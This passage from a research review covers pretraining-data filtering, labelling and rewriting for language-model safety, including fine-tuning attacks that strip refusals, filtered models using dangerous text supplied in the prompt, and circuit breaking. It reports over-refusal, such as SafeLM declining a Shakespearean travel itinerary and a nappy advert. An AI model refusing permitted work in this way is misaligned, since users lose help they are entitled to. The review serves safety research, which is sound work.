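| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Adding verdicts to the pretraining data did not help on its own, and it made the AdvBench result much worse. Most of the protection came from post-training that taught the model to use the verdicts in its answers, and pretraining with verdicts improved the result further. A model can evidently learn to judge text in pretraining without applying that judgement when it answers a request.

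More frequent verdicts also helped: in a smaller model, prefilling succeeded 21.2% of the time with a verdict every 100 words and 39.4% with one every 300. The method gave the best protection at every size tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But models given verdicts only in post-training quickly got better at recognizing harm as size increased, so the advantage of labelling the pretraining data may be smaller for a large commercial model.

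### Labelling costs and mistakes

Filtering and labelling both require classifying the whole corpus. But finer labels need more work, and rewriting requires a language model to generate billions of tokens. Maini and colleagues produced about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text.

Li and colleagues report that their optimized pipeline can process 100 billion tokens in about 3,200 chip-hours on Nvidia H200s. The pipeline also supports a version of the method in which a 20-billion-parameter model writes a short hint after each verdict, and the hints may account for much of that time. Pretraining each model in the timing study took 32 H100 chips six to seven days, or roughly 830 chip-hours per 100 billion tokens. Processing the text could therefore take several times more computing than training a small model on it. For a much larger model, processing would be far smaller relative to training,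 because the computing needed for training grows with the size of the model while the computing needed for labelling stays the same.

Classifiers also make mistakes. While choosing a classifier, Maini and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave an article about robotic sunglasses a harm score of 4 out of 5, citing self-harm and radiation. Filtering would remove this article, rewriting might turn it into a warning about sunglasses, and labelling would teach the model that sunglasses are dangerous. Mistakes like these could make a model refuse harmless requests.

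### Does SafeLM refuse too much?

Maini and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether SafeLM, the model they released, refuses too many harmless requests. In their introduction they mention a modest loss of helpfulness through over-refusal, but in their results section they report no apparent loss, based on a test of 300 harmless requests that sound controversial or harmful.

Li and colleagues tested SafeLM on 300 everyday requests and judged 88.7% of its answers helpful, compared with 93.7% for their ordinary model and 96.0% for the model with safety reflections. SafeLM refused to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan, calling the style culturally inappropriate. It also refused to write a nappy advertisement because the product was for children.

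On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, SafeLM scored 13.1% and the ordinary model 27.4%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to severe over-refusal. That doesn't seem to be the full explanation, since SafeLM answered most everyday requests helpfully. Its post-training data was also different and may have taught it less about following instructions. SafeLM's answers to the everyday requests were better than the ordinary model's in a direct comparison, perhaps because it had trained on six times as much text.

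The timing study offers a cleaner comparison because all its models had the same post-training. The models trained on rewritten text and refusals from early in pretraining complied with slightly more harmless requests under ordinary sampling, but refused slightly more under Safe Beam Search. So the pretraining data may not be the main cause of SafeLM's odd refusals.

### When outsiders control the fine-tuning

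Safety reflections resist fine-tuning only if the owner keeps control of the model. In the main tests by Li and colleagues, the owner mixes a few of the original post-training examples into each customer's data and makes every answer begin with a verdict. With both measures, the attack success rate was 0% after fine-tuning on mathematics and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers.

Someone who downloads the weights can skip both precautions, and without them the rates rose to 20.75% and 79.5%. The model stopped writing verdicts after enough fine-tuning on data that lacked them. Even with the short hints added, attack success still reached 33.5% after mathematics training.

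Reflections teach the model to check its answers but do not remove its knowledge of harmful subjects, so fine-tuning that undoes the checking makes that knowledge available again.

### Rewriting and labelling weapons text

The same weakness matters most for weapons knowledge. The danger of a racist rant is largely that the model will repeat it, so a rewrite can help by explaining the racism without the abuse. But if a rewritten method for making a nerve agent keeps the ingredients and steps, they are just as useful to an attacker, even with a warning at the top. In MedSafetyWorld, the invented world of drugs and symptoms, models trained on text with such warnings revealed the harmful facts more often than models trained on filtered text.

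The rewriting instructions that Maini and colleagues used are therefore a poor fit for this subject, because they tell the language model to keep as much knowledge as possible. Their scoring system focuses on tone, sensitive themes and instructions for illegal acts, so a dry chemistry paper could receive a low score and stay in the corpus unchanged. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* acknowledges that its methods probably need further work to deal with biological weapons and cybersecurity.

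Labels have a similar problem because they leave every dangerous detail in the training data. If a model has learned that a certain marker precedes weapons instructions, an attacker who can insert that marker may extract the instructions more easily, just as the toxic label in INST can make a model produce toxic text.

Refusal dialogues are more promising because they do not need the dangerous details. A model can learn to decline a request for a nerve agent from a conversation that never mentions how to make one. A developer could remove the technical passages, keep news reports, histories of attacks and arms-control treaties, and add refusals and safety verdicts to them. The model could still learn from this text why people want such weapons and what harm they do. These studies did not test that combination, and it would work only if a model can recognize a dangerous technical request when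 it knows little about the technique.

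## Removing medical knowledge: can the model still recognize and refuse the topic?

Rathi and Radford ran the most direct test of whether a model can refuse requests about a subject it never learned. They removed medicine from the pretraining data and then trained the models to refuse medical questions. A model pretrained with medical words hidden learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered model did, but a model pretrained without medical documents refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

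### Why medicine stands in for weapons

Existing tests of weapons knowledge are so hard that small models would fail them with or without a filter. But models the size of those Rathi and Radford pretrained, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, can learn a measurable amount of medicine from the educational web pages in FineWeb-Edu. A medical filter also has to spare a closely related subject, biology, just as a weapons filter has to spare ordinary chemistry and microbiology.

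The medical filter removed text on symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs, human physiology, immunology and virology. Psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and non-medical biochemistry stayed in the training data. Any developer filtering out weapons knowledge would have to draw a similarly debatable line.

Medicine is a broader topic than the dangerous knowledge it stands in for. Rathi and Radford's document classifier labeled 18% of the documents as medical, whereas knowledge of how to build a biological weapon is a small part of biology. Filtering out medicine therefore removes a whole vocabulary, which a narrow weapons filter would not do.

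### Documents, masked words and hidden words

Rathi and Radford compared document filtering with two kinds of token filtering. In *loss masking*, the medical words stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In *token removal*, a placeholder replaces each medical word, so the model neither receives the word as input nor is trained to predict it.

They used a sparse autoencoder to decide which tokens were medical. This tool breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, each of which usually responds to one theme. They took one already fitted to Google's Gemma 2 9B model and had Claude models describe its features and pick out the medical ones, which left 600. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly, or activated at least one and was next to a token already marked as medical. The second rule extends the label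 from "catheter" to "insert the catheter".

Running a large model over a whole corpus would cost too much, so they trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels. It uses the text on both sides of a word, because a word like "virus" can mean an infection or a computer program. Its F1 score was 0.894 on web pages.

Medical tokens were spread widely through the corpus, and only about 23% of documents contained none. In documents the classifier judged medical, only half the tokens were medical. Filtering out whole documents therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves many medical tokens in the corpus.

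### What the filtered models no longer knew

All the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Rathi and Radford also estimated that, at the largest model size, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as a filtered one with about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's training compute for token removal, and about 1/30 for document filtering. Filtering barely affected the models' general abilities, although token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology.

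When asked to explain in their own words how adults usually get botulism, the models gave very different answers. The document-filtered model gave contaminated food as the cause but named the wrong bacteria. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the one trained with token removal described it as a result of cell division.

### Recognizing medical text

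To test recognition, Rathi and Radford fitted linear probes to each model's activations, using about two million tokens labelled medical or non-medical. The probes for filtered models were only slightly less accurate than those for unfiltered ones. Small models trained with token filtering did somewhat worse, but the gap closed as model size increased.

This is encouraging, though the probes may have relied on the surrounding text. A sentence containing "patients" or "trial" is often about medicine, even if the model never learned what the drug's name means. The classifier's training documents also came largely from academic archives, including two medical ones, so differences in writing style between archives could have helped the probes.

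The botulism answers suggest that a readable signal does not always affect what a model writes. A model that attributes botulism to social media apparently treats it as a social problem. If that model had been trained to decline medical questions, it would have needed some other cue to decline one about botulism.

### Training the models to refuse

Rathi and Radford then tested refusal directly. They fine-tuned chat-trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on two datasets. HealthSearchQA contains health questions that people type into search engines, such as whether lung cancer can be cured, and the models learned to refuse these in one sentence. Alpaca contains general requests, which the models learned to answer normally. A Claude model judged whether each response to new questions from both datasets was a refusal.

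Rathi and Radford ran the refusal training with three random seeds. They also tried a version in which the models refused with one special token instead of a sentence. The table compares each treatment's results with those of the unfiltered baseline, except where noted.

| Treatment | Medical questions refused | Harmless requests refused | With a one-token refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice the baseline rate | No notable increase | Substantially more medical refusals than the baseline |
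| Loss masking | Slightly fewer than the baseline | No notable increase | About as good as the baseline |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more often than harmless requests | Almost as often as medical questions | Slightly worse than the baseline, with few harmless refusals |

These results contradict the simple form of the worry about filtering, that a model must know a subject to refuse questions about it. The model with the least medical knowledge refused medical questions most reliably. The strictly filtered model in MedSafetyWorld also learned to refuse questions about outcomes missing from its pretraining data.

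If the model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, the baseline can't have refused more than half of them, even though it had been fine-tuned to refuse this kind of question. Commercial assistants get far more refusal training than this baseline did. With more examples, the baseline might catch up, in which case token removal would make refusal easier to teach without making the finished model safer.

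The poor result for document filtering also depends on how the model has to refuse. When the models only had to produce one special token, the document-filtered model rarely refused harmless requests. So it could tell the two datasets apart reasonably well, but had trouble applying the distinction when it wrote in sentences. General weakness probably isn't the cause, because all the models answered Alpaca requests about equally well before refusal training.

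The two datasets differ in form as well as subject. HealthSearchQA consists of short questions, while many Alpaca requests are instructions to write, edit or list something. A model could therefore do fairly well by refusing anything that looks like a search query. Adding short questions on other subjects, such as "Can a cracked violin be repaired?", would show whether the models had learned to refuse medical questions or short questions in general.

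Rathi and Radford repeated the refusal training with three seeds, which gives some protection against luck at that stage, but they did not repeat the pretraining, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between pretraining runs. They also did not test whether the refusals survive jailbreaks or benign fine-tuning, which caused most of the damage in the experiments by Maini and colleagues.

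### Familiar and unfamiliar words

The result seems to conflict with the toxicity experiments, in which Longpre and colleagues found worse detection after filtering and the Harvard team found better detection after adding 4chan posts. Rathi and Radford reconcile the findings by arguing that a model only needs to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones to refuse a filtered subject, whereas insults consist of familiar words.

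A model that relies on unfamiliarity should have trouble telling two unfamiliar subjects apart, because unfamiliarity doesn't distinguish them. To test this, they fitted probes to 61-million-parameter models, using papers on neurology and infectious disease from medRxiv, an archive of medical research. The filtered models could separate either field from non-medical text about as well as the baseline. But the models trained with token filtering were substantially worse at separating the two fields from each other than both the baseline and the document-filtered model.

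The pattern fits their explanation well, but it comes from the smallest models in the study, and the gap on the easier task closed as the models got larger. Nobody yet knows whether a 1.8-billion-parameter model would have the same trouble with neurology and infectious disease.

The explanation may also account for the ranking of the treatments. Token removal leaves the numbers that represent a purely medical word almost unchanged from the start of pretraining, so the word should be easy to pick out. Loss masking weakens this cue, since the model still reads the word and learns to use it to predict the non-medical words that follow. Document filtering only makes medical words rarer, so the model has neither the baseline's knowledge of medicine nor a sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar words. This is a guess about the mechanism, and it doesn't explain why the document-filtered model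 did much better with a one-token refusal.

Another possibility is that the unfiltered model refuses less because it has learned to continue a question about lung cancer with a fluent, often correct answer, and refusal training has to override that tendency. A model with only weak and muddled predictions about cancer may be easier to train to refuse.

Questions about rare but harmless subjects could help distinguish these accounts. If unfamiliarity drives refusal, a model trained with token removal should also refuse questions that contain invented words or obscure craft jargon missing from its training data. The Alpaca requests probably wouldn't show this, since most are about everyday matters.

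### Whether unfamiliarity would work for weapons

Rathi and Radford's explanation makes the medical result less reassuring about weapons than it first appears. Their filter hid most medical vocabulary, but a filter aimed only at weapons would leave in microbiology textbooks, so the model would still learn words such as "culture", "dose" and "aerosol" from harmless text. A request for help with a weapon would then combine familiar words in an unfamiliar way. Rathi and Radford describe toxicity in the same way, and they accept that filtering makes it harder to recognize.

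A developer could restore the cue by filtering out all of virology, as the medical filter did. But then the model could not help students, nurses or vaccine researchers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities closely tied to useful ones. It gives offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as an example.

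### Two questions about growing a virus

Consider two questions:

1. How do laboratories grow the common cold virus?
2. How do laboratories grow the smallpox virus?

The two questions differ only in the name of the virus. A biology student might ask the first, and an assistant should answer it. The second calls for much more caution, because detailed help could bring back an eradicated disease.

An unfiltered model is trained on text saying that smallpox killed enormous numbers of people and that governments fear its use as a weapon. Refusal training can build on those associations. Token removal would probably hide the name wherever it appears, including in histories and in news reports about terrorism. The training text might still show that officials feared an attack with something unnamed, but the model would have no way to connect that fear with the unfamiliar word "smallpox" in a user's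 question.

If refusal training then teaches this model to decline questions about viruses, it will decline both dangerous and legitimate ones, and its refusal rate on the dangerous ones will look excellent. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 leading models on biology prompts about ordinary drug targets and about pathogens. It exposes this problem with a measure called Youden's J, which is the share of dangerous questions a model refuses minus the share of legitimate ones it refuses. A model that refuses 95% of both kinds has a J of zero, while one that refuses 80% of the dangerous questions and 5% of the legitimate ones has a J of 0.75.

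Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering does not allow fine-grained control over several removed subjects. They consider coarse recognition sufficient because the model only needs to refuse questions it cannot answer. That is reasonable when the model has to answer from memory, since a student whose first question is refused loses little if the model would otherwise have written a paragraph about cell division.

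A filtered model can still encounter harmful knowledge when a user pastes in a paper or the model searches the web. O'Brien and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering does not stop a model from using harmful knowledge supplied in the prompt. The model therefore has to decide which papers to summarize. Refusing every virology paper would be unreasonable because it would turn away students as well as attackers.

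A filtered model can still make this decision from signs of bad intent in everyday language, as with the question about the neighbour's dog. A developer could also list the most dangerous viruses and include questions about each in refusal training. The model would then learn to refuse questions that name them, much as the models in MedSafetyWorld could learn from their refusal examples. But such a list can't cover a dangerous technique applied to a virus missing from the list.

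### Does knowing the subject make refusal more precise?

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answers it is supposed to withhold. They worked with models that had finished ordinary pretraining, mainly Qwen2.5-14B. Their dangerous questions came from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and their legitimate ones were 166 virology questions from the MMLU exam.

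Legitimate virology questions are hard to separate from dangerous ones. When Lee and colleagues reduced the activations of a refusal-trained model to two dimensions, 43% of the legitimate questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the dangerous ones. After ordinary refusal training, the model refused 97 of the 166 legitimate questions (58%).

The alternative, Token Inoculation, keeps the dangerous knowledge and ties it to a special marker. Further pretraining puts the marker in front of hazardous sentences. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer dangerous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. Users never get the marker, so the model refuses their dangerous questions. The model declined only 33 (20%) of the legitimate virology questions.

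When the models had to write out their answers, those given ordinary refusal training refused 94.7% of dangerous questions and 48.2% of legitimate ones, a J of 0.47. With Token Inoculation, they refused 87.9% and 30.1%, a J of 0.58. They distinguished the two kinds of question better with Token Inoculation, but refused fewer of the dangerous ones.

Ordinary refusal training might have worked better with different examples. Its harmless data consisted of general conversation, common-sense puzzles and grade-school science, with no advanced virology questions for the model to answer. Nothing in the data showed where refusals should stop, which is probably why they spread to the whole field.

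In a second experiment, which is more relevant to filtering, Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning examples that carried the marker, from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more of their dangerous knowledge refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. The correlation was 0.68 with longer written answers.

This supports the view that knowledge helps a model draw fine distinctions, but it is indirect evidence about filtering. All the models had read about virology in pretraining, and the less knowledgeable ones had then trained on wrong answers, which may confuse a model in ways that ignorance doesn't. A better test would compare the J scores of filtered and unfiltered models after the same refusal training, with legitimate virology questions included as examples to answer.

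The wording of refusals may matter too. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that training on stock refusal statements makes models rely on superficial cues, so they may refuse harmless questions such as "Where can I shoot a good photo?" Training only on the reasons for refusing reduced these mistakes while keeping a similar level of safety. Rathi and Radford trained their models on one-sentence refusals, which probably encouraged a coarse rule. Reasons might help a filtered model less than an ordinary one, since a model trained without text about smallpox can memorize an explanation of its dangers without being able to apply it to a related virus.

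### Refusing from ignorance and refusing because of harm

If a filtered model refuses because a subject is unfamiliar, its refusals resemble a model's admission that it doesn't know something. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined how closely that kind of refusal is related to refusing for safety.

They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. One prompt in each set asks for information the model cannot have, such as a fact about an invented person. Another asks for something it should not provide, such as private details about a real person. The other two are answerable versions of these. They ran the prompts through three open models, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and through a version of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal.

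The two kinds of refusal looked similar in the models' activations. The shift from an answerable prompt to one the model could not answer had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 with the shift from a harmless prompt to a harmful one, at the layer where the two were most similar. A probe trained to detect harmful prompts was 80% to 86% accurate at detecting unanswerable ones, but a probe trained on unanswerable prompts was only 58% to 63% accurate on harmful ones, where guessing would give 50%.

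Teaching a filtered model to decline unfamiliar subjects may therefore do little to help it recognize harmful requests about familiar ones. It would still need separate training on threats, fraud and other familiar harms. The order of the two kinds of training can also matter. When Son and colleagues taught a model to refuse harmful requests first and questions it lacked the knowledge to answer second, its general ability fell substantially, while the reverse order preserved it.

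None of these models was trained on a filtered corpus, and an invented person differs from a real subject removed from the training data. Probe accuracy also can't show which signal a model will use when it answers. Running the same prompts through Rathi and Radford's models would test their explanation more directly. If that explanation is right, a medical question should produce activations in a model trained with token removal similar to those for a question about an invented person.

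### Most weapons filters remove documents

The known weapons filters mostly remove whole documents, the treatment that did worst in the refusal test. Anthropic's filter and the one behind the *Deep Ignorance* models both did this. Other companies' practices are unknown. According to EleutherAI, some model providers report filtering for safety, but none describe their methods.

This is a reason to test those models for over-refusal, but it is weak evidence that they over-refuse. The failure appeared only with refusals written as sentences. Document filtering also did better than token filtering at separating neurology from infectious disease, which is closer to the distinction that the two virus questions require. Document filtering keeps news reports and histories that mention smallpox in passing, unless the classifier judges them to be about the forbidden subject. A developer may therefore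 have to choose between a model that reliably refuses a whole field and one that is better at distinguishing topics within that field.

A token filter narrower than Rathi and Radford's could hide laboratory methods but keep the names of viruses, which would let a model learn which viruses people fear. Experts would have to label the dangerous phrases in each paper accurately. But Rathi and Radford found that a token classifier trained just on labels for whole sentences or documents did only slightly worse than one trained on labelled tokens, so the labelling need not be prohibitively difficult.

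At least one small experiment has tested filtering on text related to weapons. *Bergson* (2026), which describes software for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data, reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on biosecurity text. Removing the tokens that the software identified as most influential raised the model's loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing random tokens. The experiment measured the model's knowledge but not its refusals, and the filtering was applied to fine-tuning data rather than a pretraining corpus.

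### A rerun with a stronger attack on the knowledge

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the knowledge part of the medical experiment with models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need for fine-tuning before a filtered model could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. They also tested document filtering with *suppression*, where one step after every 50 ordinary training steps makes the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. The table gives the number of fine-tuning tokens in millions, and a higher number means the model is more resistant.

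| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the rerun, token removal again resisted fine-tuning better than document filtering, but by a smaller margin than in the original study. At 1.03 billion parameters, it roughly doubled the attacker's work compared with document filtering, while Rathi and Radford's figures for their 1.8-billion-parameter models imply a factor of nearly nine. The advantage grew with model size in the rerun, so the original study's larger models may explain part of the difference. The two teams also used different optimizers and filter settings.

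The rerun gives weaker support to the claim that token filtering is the more precise method. In the largest models, token filtering raised the loss by 3.04 on medical exam questions and 1.01 on biology questions, while document filtering raised it by 1.27 and 0.44. With both methods, the loss rose about three times as much on medicine as on biology, so token filtering looks stronger here but hardly more selective. A firmer comparison would tune the two methods to remove the same amount of medical knowledge.

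All these attacks need little training data. Even with suppression, the 2.09 million tokens required are about 0.01% of what the largest model trained on. An attacker who has the weights and suitable text can teach the model the subject again, and any refusals that depended on the subject being unfamiliar might then disappear.

Glarou and Jaggi did not report how well their models recognize or refuse medical questions, so Rathi and Radford's refusal result still lacks an independent check. Unlike a model trained only on filtered data, a suppressed model processes medical documents and learns to predict them badly. This could give it a clear internal signal that a text is medical, or it could disrupt the representations that refusal training needs. Glarou and Jaggi have released their code, so another team could pretrain the models again and test refusal.

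### Deciding by user instead of by question

A provider doesn't have to rely on a filtered model to tell the two virus questions apart. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and giving trusted users one with full knowledge. Training two large models is expensive, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a cheaper way to do something similar. They add small modules to a network and train it so that what it learns about virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics is stored mainly in the matching module. The provider switches on a module only for users with a legitimate need.

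With its modules turned off, the network performed much like a model trained on filtered data. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size on the removed subjects and stayed small on other subjects. This agrees with the medical results.

Under this arrangement, a vaccine laboratory could get a useful answer about smallpox from a model that knows virology. That model would still need to refuse some requests, but it would know enough to judge them. A student without special access would get the model that never learned how laboratories grow the common cold virus.

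## Weapons-knowledge filters: what has been measured about refusal

Several developers have filtered weapons-related text out of pretraining data, but their published tests mostly measure what the models know. The table covers two studies and two released models. An "unfiltered twin" in the last column is a model that differs only in being trained on the unfiltered corpus.

| Models | What the developer removed | What the tests measured | Refusal tested? | Unfiltered twin? |
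|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* models (EleutherAI) | Documents containing terms from a biology list | Biology knowledge, before and after attacks | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's experimental models (Chen and colleagues) | Documents that a CBRN classifier scored as harmful | Weapons-related knowledge and general ability | No | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | Not described in detail | Refusal of dangerous biology requests | Yes | No |
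| Beam (Reflection AI) | Sexual content, personal data and hacking material | Knowledge and refusal | Yes | No |

The studies that could isolate the effect of a filter did not test refusal. Researchers have tested refusal in other models, but none of those models has a counterpart that differs only in whether its pretraining data was filtered.

### A keyword filter for dangerous biology

For *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford to pretrain 6.9-billion-parameter models. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture that included scientific papers. One model trained on the full corpus, and the others trained on filtered versions.

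The filter uses a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers related to biological threats. It flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. The strictest version removes every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pretraining corpus. Milder versions pass the flagged documents to a classifier and return those it classifies as harmless to the corpus.

The list includes broad terms such as "coronaviruses", "viral evolution" and "bioinformatics". In one test it caught 98% of the threat-related documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat-related. The mildest version of the filter, which relied on the classifier, removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth as many as the list alone.

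Much of the removed text was therefore ordinary biology and medicine. Some of it may have been text that teaches a model why people fear certain viruses, such as a long news article about an outbreak. If so, the filter could have weakened the model's ability to recognize harm as well as its knowledge of biology, but the team did not test this.

### What the filtered models did not know

The team measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test that Lee and colleagues also used. People can do well on this test without knowing any biology, since choosing the longest answer is correct 46% of the time. The team dropped 405 questions, about a third of the test, that three language models answered correctly from the answer options alone. It also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others.

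The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score about 25% on every test.

| Filter | WMDP-Bio without the guessable questions | WMDP-Bio, rating each answer separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Word list throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Word list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

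On the harder version, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. They stayed above chance when they could compare the options, perhaps because they still used clues in the wording.

The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 threat-related papers, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's, whereas protections that developers add in post-training usually fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores. Refusal is more fragile. In the experiment by Maini and colleagues, fine-tuning on school mathematics weakened it.

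Different tests may explain why document filtering held up better in these results than in Glarou and Jaggi's rerun of the medical experiment, where about 0.1 million tokens undid it. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve quickly as the model learns their vocabulary and style. WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts, which probably take much more text to learn. Anyone who has the papers could run EleutherAI's attack with little computing power, since it took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips.

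None of these tests involves refusal. The team left out instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to act as an assistant, because its tests consisted of single questions. The models had therefore never learned to decline a request. WMDP-Bio measures only whether an answer is correct, so a model that tried to answer every question about anthrax and got them all wrong would look very safe.

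### Which harms filtering suits

Maini and colleagues and the Harvard team found that models can become safer when they train on some harmful text, which appears to conflict with EleutherAI's results. EleutherAI proposes that this finding applies only to *propensities*, such as writing abuse or trying to comply with a harmful request, which require no precise information. *Knowledge*, on this view, consists of precise facts that come from a small share of the training documents, so a filter can keep it out.

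As evidence, the team cites its own attacks on the models of Maini and colleagues, in which the filtered model was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. Rathi and Radford's medical experiment is also consistent with the team's claim, since token filtering removed knowledge without harming refusal.

However, this proposal classes attempted compliance with harmful requests as a propensity, which puts refusal in the group that filtering may not help and could make worse. A biology filter could remove all the knowledge it targets and still leave a model that tries, though badly, to help anyone who asks for a weapon.

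The claim about knowledge is also open to doubt because it depends on dangerous facts being confined to a small set of documents. In MedSafetyWorld, a filtered model worked out harmful answers from harmless sentences, and a capable model might do something similar with ordinary microbiology. EleutherAI's filter removed a wide range of biology, which makes such inference harder, but the group's models were too weak to show how much a leading model could infer.

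Some biological models, such as those that predict protein sequences, never learn to refuse requests, so filtering their training data can't damage refusal, and protection has to come entirely from what they don't know. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies models of several sizes pretrained on differently filtered data and measures how much computing it takes to restore the lost ability. Developers of other biological models have left out viral proteins or the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms.

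### When the dangerous text is in the prompt

EleutherAI tested what a filtered model does with dangerous text in its prompt. It had a Claude model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts of threat-related papers. The tested models answered every question twice, once from memory (closed-book) and once with the abstract in the prompt (open-book).

The filtered models scored close to chance from memory, but EleutherAI reports that they did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given the abstract. They had kept the general ability to find answers in a passage, including a dangerous one.

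The test may overstate the danger. The team designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert who has the abstract, and such a person hardly needs a model to answer them. The team also notes that anyone whose model can find dangerous information through a search tool could use the same tool directly. The questions did not test whether a model can explain a difficult protocol or work out why an experiment failed, which would be more useful to an attacker.

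Recognition matters most for a filtered model when the prompt supplies the dangerous text, because the model's ignorance no longer limits the harm. The open-book test measured whether models could use that text, but not whether they would notice the danger or, after refusal training, decline.

The team suggests that a provider could put the same ability to benign use by giving only trusted scientists access to a filtered model connected to a database of sensitive papers.

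### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking protected the models on the open-book test. This method trains small add-on modules at several layers of a finished model, using both harmless and dangerous text. Suppose a layer produces activations *h* for a passage without the modules and *h′* with them. Training keeps *h′* close to *h* on harmless text but makes it roughly perpendicular to *h* on dangerous text. The layers above then no longer receive the information they need, and the model fails to answer properly.

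Filtered models with circuit breaking did badly on the dangerous questions even when the prompt contained the answer. They also resisted several other attacks better than models with either method alone. But fine-tuning quickly removes circuit breaking, and none of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with a prompt containing the answer.

This result is an indirect clue about recognition. To disrupt dangerous passages and leave others alone, a model must distinguish them somewhere in its activations. The filtered models evidently did so, although they had trained on very little threat-related biology. They needed examples of such material to learn to do this, so the developer had to bring back some of the filtered subject in post-training.

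The models may have learned a coarse distinction. The open-book test contained only threat-related questions, so it does not show whether the same models could still help a student with a harmless virology paper. They may have had the same problem as the model in the medical experiment, which could tell medicine from other subjects but had trouble telling two kinds of medicine apart.

Circuit breaking also differs from refusal in that a disrupted model may give the user a wrong answer rather than no answer. Lee and colleagues tested RMU, a related method that alters a model's weights to suppress dangerous knowledge. When they asked the altered model to write out answers to dangerous biology questions, it refused 0.4% of them and answered 91.2% incorrectly.

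Some wrong answers were still unsafe. Lee and colleagues used three language models to check responses for usable hazardous details, such as materials or quantities, and counted a response if any of the three found some. They counted 13.8% of responses from the RMU model and 6.9% from the Token Inoculation model, which mostly refused. On the 142 questions whose correct answers contained such details, the figures were 38.7% and 8.5%. The RMU model had been trained on virology before it was altered, so a model trained on filtered data would probably have fewer true details to reveal. But a developer who relies on a model's ignorance for safety should check what its wrong answers contain as well as counting them.

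### Anthropic's 33% reduction

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. They added examples to the filtered set from a larger pool so that both sets were the same size. With the filter threshold at 0.939, accuracy on multiple-choice questions from WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%.

The team describes this as a 33% reduction, although the raw score fell by only 2.9 percentage points. The larger figure compares how far each model scored above the 25% that guessing would give:

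(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

The filtered model kept about two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing and lost the other third.

Subtracting chance is reasonable, because a model that guesses at random still scores 25%. But it makes a small change look large when the original score is close to chance. If each model could answer some questions and guessed at random on the rest, the unfiltered model could answer about 12% of the questions and the filtered one about 8%. Subtracting chance also magnifies the effect of the reported uncertainty of 0.4 points on each score. If that is one standard error, the standard error of the 33% figure is between five and six percentage points.

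By the same calculation, EleutherAI's strictest filter removed about 42% of the advantage on the WMDP-Bio questions left after the team dropped the guessable ones, and all of it on the harder version. The two results are only roughly comparable because the models, subjects and questions differed, but they show that how effective a filter appears can depend on the test.

Anthropic's filter caused no significant drop on the other tests, which covered natural science, mathematics, code, prose and general knowledge. Chen and colleagues did not report whether the filtered model could recognize a dangerous request or would refuse one. Their F1 scores for detecting harm, which were as high as 0.96, are for the classifiers they considered using as filters. They left to later work the question of how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore by fine-tuning or by putting information in the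 prompt.

### Why Anthropic turned to separate classifiers

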